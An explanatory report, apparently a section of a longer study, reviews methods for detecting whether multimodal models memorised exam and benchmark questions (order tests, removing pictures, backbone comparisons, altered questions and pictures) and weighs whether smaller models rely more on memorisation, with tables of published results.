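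Here e is how easy the question's answer is to predict, g is how strongly a particular model's score responds to that ease, b is a constant for the model, and d is the effect of memorisation. Subtracting the median of the other models leaves:

difference = (g − median g) × e + (b − median b) + d

Even when d is zero, a model with a high g gets a large difference on easy questions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B had unusually low scores throughout SLAKE-En, which lowered the median and made the other models look suspicious. The method flagged only closed questions, such as those with yes-or-no answers. In a simulation with no contamination, it still flagged 30.7 per cent of the questions for a model.

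The study therefore warns against using this comparison without a baseline model that could not have trained on the material. The baseline matters for claims about size because small and large models may also differ in g, which could produce a size pattern even without memorisation. For the June 2025 school papers, the older Qwen2.5-VL models could again serve as the baseline.

### Does the model recognise the order of the questions?

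The medical study also used an order test. A model trained on a dataset file may assign the questions a higher probability in their published order than in a random one, so the study compared each published order with 10,000 random ones.

On SLAKE-En, the published order stood out for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, with a p-value of 0.0005, but not for BLIP-2 or a second outside baseline. On PathVQA, it stood out for LLaVA-OneVision-7B but also for BLIP-2, a result the study attributes to how the file groups its questions. On a public copy of OmniMedVQA, the order stood out for all five medical and general models but not for BLIP-2. The signal was weakest for MedGemma-4B, the smallest of the five, and was no longer significant after a strict correction for the number of tests. The models come from different developers, so this is weak evidence about the effect of model size.

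There is reason for caution even about the results that survived the baseline check. The medical study could repeat the shuffling using saved scores for individual questions, without rerunning the models. A score calculated for one question alone can't reflect a memory of which question came before it. The test may instead have detected that questions of similar difficulty sit together in the file, in a pattern that suits some models and not others.

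A version that presents the questions together could work on school papers, because every copy of a paper has the same question order. It would need an outside baseline too, since the questions often get harder through a paper. It could show only that a model had seen a paper, not that it had learned the answers.

### Taking the picture away

An image-removal test checks whether a model needs the picture to answer an illustrated question. A model that can answer without it may be recalling the answer. Mukherjee and Ghosh cropped the diagrams out of their screenshots of India's 2025 engineering entrance exam and left the text. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

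| | With diagrams | Diagrams cropped | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 12.4 | 11.6 | 0.8 |
| InternVL3-78B | 23.6 | 21.6 | 2.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.6 | 26.3 | 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 37.1 | 28.4 | 8.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.8 | 38.4 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.5 | 66.3 | 13.2 |
| GPT-5 | 79.5 | 62.6 | 16.8 |

Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score fell the least without the diagrams, by 0.8 points, which is one or two questions out of 190. But it was already scoring close to chance with the diagrams, so the small drop doesn't show that it can do without them.

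Mukherjee and Ghosh suggest that open models rely mainly on patterns in the text, but not all the larger open models fit that description. Llama 4 Scout lost 23 per cent of its score without the diagrams, slightly more than GPT-5, which lost 21 per cent.

GPT-5's result also shows that a model can answer correctly without the picture and without having memorised the question, since the 2025 exam took place after GPT-5's stated training cutoff. About 30 per cent of the questions in the full collection need their picture. If the same is true of the 2025 exam, and GPT-5 is normally as accurate on those questions as on the rest, getting them all wrong would have lowered its score by about 24 points. Its score fell by about 17, so it apparently answered a fair number of them correctly.

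Mukherjee and Ghosh report results with the diagrams cropped out only for the 2025 exam paper. Researchers would have to do the same with the 2019 to 2024 papers to look for recall. If a model remembered the older answers, removing the diagrams should lower its score less on those papers than on the 2025 one.

### Why some questions don't need their picture

Lee and colleagues removed the pictures from Korean exam questions, apparently the 627 hardest in their collection. Accuracy fell from 45.2 to 20.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash and from 21.3 to 9.8 per cent for GPT-5-mini. Both models kept a little under half of their scores, despite differing greatly in ability.

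Lucky guesses may account for much of Gemini's remaining 20 per cent. About 82 per cent of the full collection is multiple-choice with one correct option. If those questions have four options each, and the hardest questions include a similar share of multiple-choice, random guessing would score about 20 per cent on the hardest questions.

Lee and colleagues then read the 60 questions that GPT-5-mini had answered correctly without the picture. In some, the text gave nearly all the necessary information. In others, subject knowledge was enough to rule out the wrong options, or the form of the options suggested what the missing diagram must look like. A model could use any of these clues on a question it had never seen.

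Small models can find such clues too. Ok and Lee (2026), in *TEMPCORE*, replaced the frames of videos with a plain grey image and put multiple-choice questions about the videos to eight models with 256 million to 8 billion parameters. Without seeing the videos, models answered up to 50 per cent of the questions correctly. For each question, Ok and Lee calculated a language independence score:

language independence = 1 − share of models that answer correctly without the video

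A score of 1 means no model could answer without seeing the video. A low score means the text was usually enough, but doesn't show why. If a question has four options, a quarter of the models should get it right by guessing, which would give a score of 0.75. The score is also an average across all eight models, so it can't show whether the smallest ones depended more on the text.

### Comparing a model with its language backbone

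A multimodal model's backbone is the text-only language model it was built from. Comparing the two helps to separate guessable questions from ones the model learned during multimodal training. Chen and colleagues used this method in 2024 when they created MMStar, a set of 1,500 questions selected to require their images. They compared three scores: the multimodal model's score with images, its score without them, and the backbone's score on the text alone. The last two give a measure of leakage:

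leakage = multimodal model's score without images − backbone's score

Chen and colleagues took each multimodal model's score without images, subtracted the score of its language-model backbone, and set negative results to zero. If a question is easy to guess from its text, the backbone should be able to guess it too, so the subtraction removes most of that effect. Some multimodal models did better without images than their backbones did, and Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that test questions had leaked into the multimodal training data.

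Qwen3-VL-8B's backbone is Qwen3-8B. This pair suits the June 2025 papers particularly well because Qwen3-8B came out before those exams, so it can have been trained on a question from them only if that question was reused from an older paper. With many other tests, the backbone may also have been trained on the questions, and subtracting its score would then hide the leak.

A positive result could still have an innocent cause. Qwen3-VL-8B had more training on school exercises than Qwen3-8B, so it may simply be better at exam questions. The March 2026 papers can measure that advantage, because neither model has seen them. Here is how the calculation would look with invented scores:

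| Illustrated questions, pictures removed | June 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | 30 | 28 |
| Multimodal model | 40 | 31 |
| Difference | 10 | 3 |

The multimodal model's general advantage is about 3 points, based on the March papers. The other 7 points of its lead on the June papers might come from questions in its multimodal training data. The backbone's scores on both sets also help correct for any difference in difficulty between them.

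Removing the picture could hide some recall, because a model that learned a question together with its picture may need the picture to recall the answer. The test should therefore also include questions written without pictures, for which the two models can receive exactly the same input.

Running the same comparison on Qwen3-VL-32B and its own backbone would help test the effect of model size. If the 8B model had a clearly larger remainder than the 32B model, even as a share of the questions each backbone got wrong, that would be direct evidence that the smaller model gained more from what it had seen in training.

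## Do smaller models lose more when a familiar question is changed?

Smaller models often lose more of their score when researchers change a question, but there is little evidence that memorisation is the reason. In one text-only study, models with fewer than 10 billion parameters lost about two-thirds of their score when "none of the others" replaced the right answer. They lost almost as much on a private exam that they are very unlikely to have seen. In a multimodal experiment, researchers trained two sizes of one model on the same test questions, and the larger model lost more when the questions changed.

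Completion and image-removal tests take away part of a question, whereas a perturbation test changes it.

### Four ways to change one question

Suppose a physics exam has a diagram of a 12-volt battery connected in series to two resistors, marked 2 ohms and 4 ohms. The task is to find the current, and the options are (A) 1 amp, (B) 2 amps, (C) 3 amps and (D) 6 amps. The total resistance is 6 ohms, so the current is 12 ÷ 6 = 2 amps, and the answer is B.

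A model that saw this question in training may remember the answer's letter or its value. The table shows how changing the question affects each kind of memory.

| Change | Right answer afterwards | Model remembers "B" | Model remembers "2 amps" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the options | D: 2 amps | Wrong | Right |
| Replace the right answer | B: none of the others | Right | Remembered answer is missing |
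| Reword the text | B: 2 amps | Right if it recognises the question | Right if it recognises the question |
| Change 4 ohms to 10 ohms in the diagram | A: 1 amp | Wrong | Wrong |

A model that can do the physics should get all four versions right. Altering the diagram is the most revealing change because the words and options stay the same but both memorised answers become wrong. Rewording is less reliable because the diagram may still trigger a memorised answer.

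### Altered questions from Chinese school exams

Zhou and colleagues, whose MDK12-Bench collection also showed lower scores on newer exam papers, altered 2,637 school questions. They replaced words with synonyms, rephrased sentences and converted questions to other types, such as multiple-choice to fill-in-the-blank. They also added borders and random specks to the pictures, inverted the colours and changed the visual style. A language model filtered out versions whose meaning had changed. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

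| Model | Original | Altered | Points lost | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Thinking | 58.1 | 41.6 | 16.5 | 28% |
| Gemini 2 Flash | 56.4 | 47.0 | 9.4 | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2 | 40.9 | 10.3 | 20% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.7 | 31.4 | 15.3 | 33% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 41.7 | 26.1 | 15.6 | 37% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 27.3 | 26.1 | 1.2 | 4% |

In these results, losses do not consistently rise or fall with model size. InternVL2.5-8B lost the largest share of its score and Qwen2-VL-7B the smallest, although the two are almost the same size. Zhou and colleagues report an average loss of 13.7 points, but the six losses in their table average 11.4.

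Qwen2-VL-7B may have lost so little because its score was already low. Both small models ended at 26.1 per cent, which could be close to the score from guessing on this mix of questions. But a floor effect doesn't fully explain the results on the easy questions, where InternVL2.5-8B fell from 48.5 to 23.5 per cent and finished behind Qwen2-VL-7B, which rose from 31.8 to 34.6.

InternVL2.5-8B may have memorised more of the easy questions, or it may cope badly with particular changes. Zhou and colleagues tried the changes separately on this model. The three text changes together cut its accuracy by 18.6 per cent, and the three picture changes cut it by 12.7 per cent. Rewording could have stopped the model from recognising questions, but turning a multiple-choice question into a fill-in-the-blank one also removes the chance of a lucky guess.

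Zhou and colleagues have interpreted such losses in different ways. In an early version of the paper, they took GPT-4o's drop in score as a sign that the model relies more on reasoning from context than on memorised knowledge. The published version lists overfitting to the training data as one possible reason leading models are sensitive to the changes. The scores fit either interpretation, because the test can't separate the effects of memorisation from those of making the questions harder.

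### The unseen-question control

Changing a question can lower a model's score without affecting recall. Inverted colours make a diagram harder to read, and a weaker model may already struggle to read the original. *Dynamic Multimodal Evaluation with Flexible Complexity by Vision-Language Bootstrapping* (2024) deliberately varies difficulty by generating easier and harder versions of existing image questions.

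The control is to make the same change to comparable questions that no model has seen, where any loss must come from the change itself. Subtracting that loss gives an estimate of the loss due to memorisation:

loss from memorisation = loss on seen questions − loss on unseen questions

Here is an example with invented scores:

| | Seen questions | Loss | Unseen questions | Loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
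| Small model | 60 → 42 | 18 | 52 → 38 | 14 | 4 |
| Large model | 92 → 84 | 8 | 86 → 82 | 4 | 4 |

The small model loses more than twice as many points as the large model on the seen questions, but only 4 points of each model's loss are specific to those questions. Those 4 points are a larger share of the questions the large model can't solve than of the questions the small model can't solve.

Zhou and colleagues had no such control, but other researchers could add one by testing the 2B, 4B, 8B and 32B versions of Qwen3-VL on two sets of questions, before and after altering both sets in the same way. The March and May 2026 exam papers in LiveK12Bench could serve as the unseen set, and older Chinese school questions from MDK12-Bench as the set the models may have seen. If the difference between the losses on the two sets grew as the models got smaller, even as a share of the questions each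 model can't solve, that would support the claim about size.

### A public exam and a private one

The best existing example of this control is text-only. *None of the Others* (Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco, 2025) took 13,346 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which is public, and 950 from a Spanish university-entrance exam that had never been public, and replaced the right option in each with "None of the other answers". To choose it, a model has to reject every other option.

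The new option was very hard for most models. Exams often include "none of the others" as a wrong answer, so a model may have learned to avoid it. Gemma 7B's accuracy fell to 7 per cent on MMLU and 9 per cent on the private exam, far below random guessing.

Sánchez Salido and colleagues measured each loss as a share of the model's original accuracy. The next table uses the English versions of both exams. The group averages were calculated for this report from the published results for 16 models.

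| | Loss on MMLU (%) | Loss on private exam (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models under 10B, average | 67.3 | 65.8 | 1.5 |
| Ten other models, average | 50.6 | 40.8 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 59.4 | 43.9 | 15.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 61.5 | 45.3 | 16.2 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 57.4 | 46.4 | 11.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 78.1 | 74.0 | 4.1 |

The small models lost 67 per cent of their score on MMLU, and the other ten models lost 51 per cent. This difference alone doesn't show that the small models rely more on memorisation, because they lost nearly as much on the private exam. The extra loss on public questions was larger for the other ten, a group that includes closed models of unpublished size.

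That doesn't establish that larger models rely more on memory. Several small models scored so low after the change that they could hardly have lost more on MMLU. The small models' average difference also depends heavily on Llama 2 7B, which lost 27.5 per cent on MMLU and 50 per cent on the private exam. Without it, the average rises from 1.5 to about 6 percentage points. The two exams also cover different subjects, so exposure may not be the only reason the losses differ.

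Comparing models within a family shows no clear pattern either. The two Llama 3 models have nearly equal differences, although one is nine times as large as the other. Of the two Mixtral mixture-of-experts models, the one with about 47 billion parameters (13 billion active) has a larger difference than the one with 141 billion (39 billion active).

Sánchez Salido and colleagues also found that a model's size did not reliably predict how much it lost. DeepSeek-R1-70B, which its developer trained to reason at length, had the smallest loss on both English exams, at 16.7 and 10 per cent. Llama 3 70B, which has the same number of parameters, lost several times as much. Training a model to reason evidently helps it to reject wrong options, whatever it has memorised.

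The researchers also looked for memorisation by comparing each exam with its translation. They report that models lost more in the original language, where they were more likely to have seen the questions. But their averages show slightly larger losses in translation. On MMLU, the loss was 56.9 per cent in the original English and 58.4 in Spanish. On the private exam, it was 49.8 per cent in the original Spanish and 50.2 in English.

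### Shuffled options and blanked-out captions

Shuffling the answer options seems less likely to make a question harder, because every word stays the same. Song and colleagues used it in MM-Detect, a set of tests for contamination in multimodal models. In the ScienceQA experiment described earlier, shuffling lowered the contaminated models' scores by 2.1 to 3.4 points.

MM-Detect also has a test for image captions, in which the model is given a picture and must fill in important words blanked out of its caption. The model then repeats the task with the caption machine-translated into Chinese and back. A model that can complete only the original wording may have seen it before. When Song and colleagues planted 1,000 captioned pictures from NoCaps, a captioning benchmark, the contaminated models lost 3.4 to 6.1 points on the translated captions, compared with 0.9 for a clean model. For both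 tests, planting fewer examples produced smaller losses.

Song and colleagues then tested twelve finished models on five benchmarks. On ScienceQA's test questions, shuffling changed the nine open models' scores by between −0.5 and +1.8 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a closed model, lost the most, at 2.4 points, and it lost 5.3 points on the training questions. Song and colleagues conclude that closed models are more contaminated.

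Shuffling the answer options can also raise scores, which memorisation can't explain. On MMStar, seven of the nine open models did better after the shuffle, and Yi-VL-6B gained 5.2 points. Models often favour a particular letter when uncertain, so moving the right answer can raise or lower their scores. Since this effect can be larger than the losses in deliberately contaminated models, a loss of 2 or 3 points is weak evidence that a model was trained on the questions.

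The caption results are inconsistent too. On NoCaps, idefics2-8b lost 5.1 points and all three closed models gained slightly. On COCO, an older captioning benchmark, the closed models lost 2.2 to 3.7 points and no open model lost more than 2.4. Song and colleagues included Vintage, a newer caption set, for contrast because they expected less leakage there, but the largest caption loss was on that set, at 5.7 points for Phi-3-vision.

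MM-Detect can't settle whether smaller models lose more, because its nine open models are all small and its other models are all closed. One of its measures would also make weaker models look more contaminated. This measure is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly before the change and incorrectly afterwards, and Song and colleagues treat a higher share as a sign that individual questions have leaked.

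Guessing produces such reversals as well. A model that guesses at random among four options has a one-in-four chance of being right before the shuffle and a three-in-four chance of being wrong afterwards:

0.25 × 0.75 = 0.19

If a model guessed at random among four options, about 19 per cent of its answers would go from right to wrong when the questions were changed, even without any memorisation. On MMStar, fuyu-8b answered 28.2 per cent of the original questions correctly, slightly better than guessing. It went from right to wrong on 17.7 per cent of the questions, compared with 5.1 per cent for InternVL2-8B, which scored 56.9 per cent on the originals.

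Shuffling can also miss contamination. Song and colleagues point out that a developer who shuffles the options during training would defeat the test. Park, Cai and colleagues later trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on MMStar's test questions three times and then rotated the options (*Contamination Detection for VLMs Using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbations*, 2025). One contaminated version's score did not drop, while the clean model's dropped 11.7 points because it now had to be right in every rotation.

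### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

Park and colleagues proposed altering the picture instead. Their method works like the resistor example:

1. Pick one of the wrong options at random to become the new right answer.
2. Ask GPT-4o to describe a picture in which that answer would be correct.
3. Give the description to an image generator, along with an outline of the original picture so that the layout stays similar.
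4. Discard any result that doesn't have one clear answer.

If the original photo showed a road with a speed limit sign, for example, the new picture would show a similar road with a different number on the sign. The researchers kept 440 of the 765 questions in RealWorldQA, which covers everyday scenes, and 495 of the 1,500 in MMStar.

Clean models did better on the altered pictures. LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 52.0 to 56.4 per cent on RealWorldQA and from 37.8 to 69.3 per cent on MMStar, partly because the generator often made the important details easier to see. Added difficulty is therefore unlikely to explain a drop in a model's score on these questions.

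Researchers still need a control when they use this method to compare models. Among four other models that Park and colleagues assumed to be clean, the gain on RealWorldQA ranged from 0.7 points for InternVL2.5-8B to 16.2 for Phi-3.5-Vision. If memorised answers reduced both gains by 10 points, InternVL2.5-8B's score would fall by 9.3 points, while Phi-3.5-Vision's would still rise by 6.2.

Park and colleagues provided such a baseline by testing the 7B and 13B versions of LLaVA-1.5 before and after fine-tuning them on all of RealWorldQA's questions. They fine-tuned each model in four ways, each updating different parts of the model. The table shows the average accuracy across the four, in per cent.

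| Passes through the test questions | 7B, original → altered | Change | 13B, original → altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.0 → 56.4 | +4.3 | 51.1 → 57.3 | +6.1 |
| 1 | 58.5 → 52.6 | −5.9 | 61.4 → 41.3 | −20.2 |
| 2 | 65.7 → 51.6 | −14.1 | 70.3 → 40.1 | −30.3 |
| 3 | 72.8 → 48.9 | −23.9 | 72.6 → 39.8 | −32.7 |

The 13B model lost more in all twelve combinations of training method and number of passes. This can't be because one model had more room to improve, since the two clean models scored almost the same on the original questions.

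After one pass, the 13B model had gained about 10 points on the original questions and the 7B model about 6, so the larger model learned the answers faster, as in most of the text-only planting experiments. After three passes, both had gained about 21 points.

After three passes, the two models' losses still differed because of their scores on the altered questions. Contamination had lowered the 13B model's score on these by about 17 points compared with its clean version, and the 7B model's by about 7. The larger model evidently gave a memorised answer more often, despite what the new picture showed. A model's loss on altered questions can therefore overstate how many marks it gained on the originals, by an amount that varies between models.

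This comparison covers one pair of models, and training settings also matter. Park and colleagues chose learning rates that would produce clearly inflated scores, so the two sizes may not have been trained equally strongly. Qwen2-VL-7B lost an average of 39.7 points after three passes, more than LLaVA-1.5-13B, which has about twice as many parameters. They trained Qwen2-VL-7B in smaller batches, so it received more updates per pass.

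More realistic exposure to the questions had much less effect. Park and colleagues mixed the RealWorldQA questions into LLaVA-1.5-7B's usual 665,000 fine-tuning examples and trained the model on the whole set once. Its score on the original questions was 51.8 per cent, no higher than the clean model's, and it fell by 1.8 points on the altered ones, or only eight questions out of 440. A leak like this would not have created a gap between scores on old and new exams.

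Exam diagrams would be difficult to alter this way because image generators handle lettering and complex geometry poorly, though researchers could redraw a circuit or triangle with ordinary drawing software. The method also works only if the answer depends on the picture, so it can't be used on the text-only questions that make up most of LiveK12Bench's mathematics section.

### A different task on the same picture

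Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Reasoning Multimodal Large Language Model*, argue that a model may still recognise a slightly changed question, while a large change may turn it into a different question. They keep the picture the same and change the task instead. The model answers a question about the picture, writes a caption, proposes its own question and checks whether a given answer is correct. Another model scores the captions and proposed questions.

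A model that has only memorised answers should do much better at answering than at the other three tasks. Liu and Zhang tested this by fine-tuning the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-VL on RealWorldQA's test questions and answers. The 3B model's accuracy at answering rose from 58.8 to 96.2 per cent and the 7B model's from 63.3 to 96.2. The smaller model gained more points, but both gained about 90 per cent of the marks they had been missing. After such heavy exposure, both scored too close to 100 per cent for much difference in recall to show.

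The smaller model got worse at some of the other tasks. Its caption score fell by 3.3 points and its score for proposing questions by 7.4, while the larger model's caption score fell by only 0.8. Fine-tuning on a narrow task may have damaged the smaller model's other skills more, which is different from memorising more answers.

The test also failed to flag the 7B model in the way Liu and Zhang predicted. They expected contamination to make a model's scores across the four tasks more uneven. The standard deviation rose slightly for the 3B model, from 11.1 to 11.8, but fell from 13.3 to 10.3 for the 7B model. Answering had been the 7B model's weakest task, so memorising the answers brought its score on that task closer to the others.
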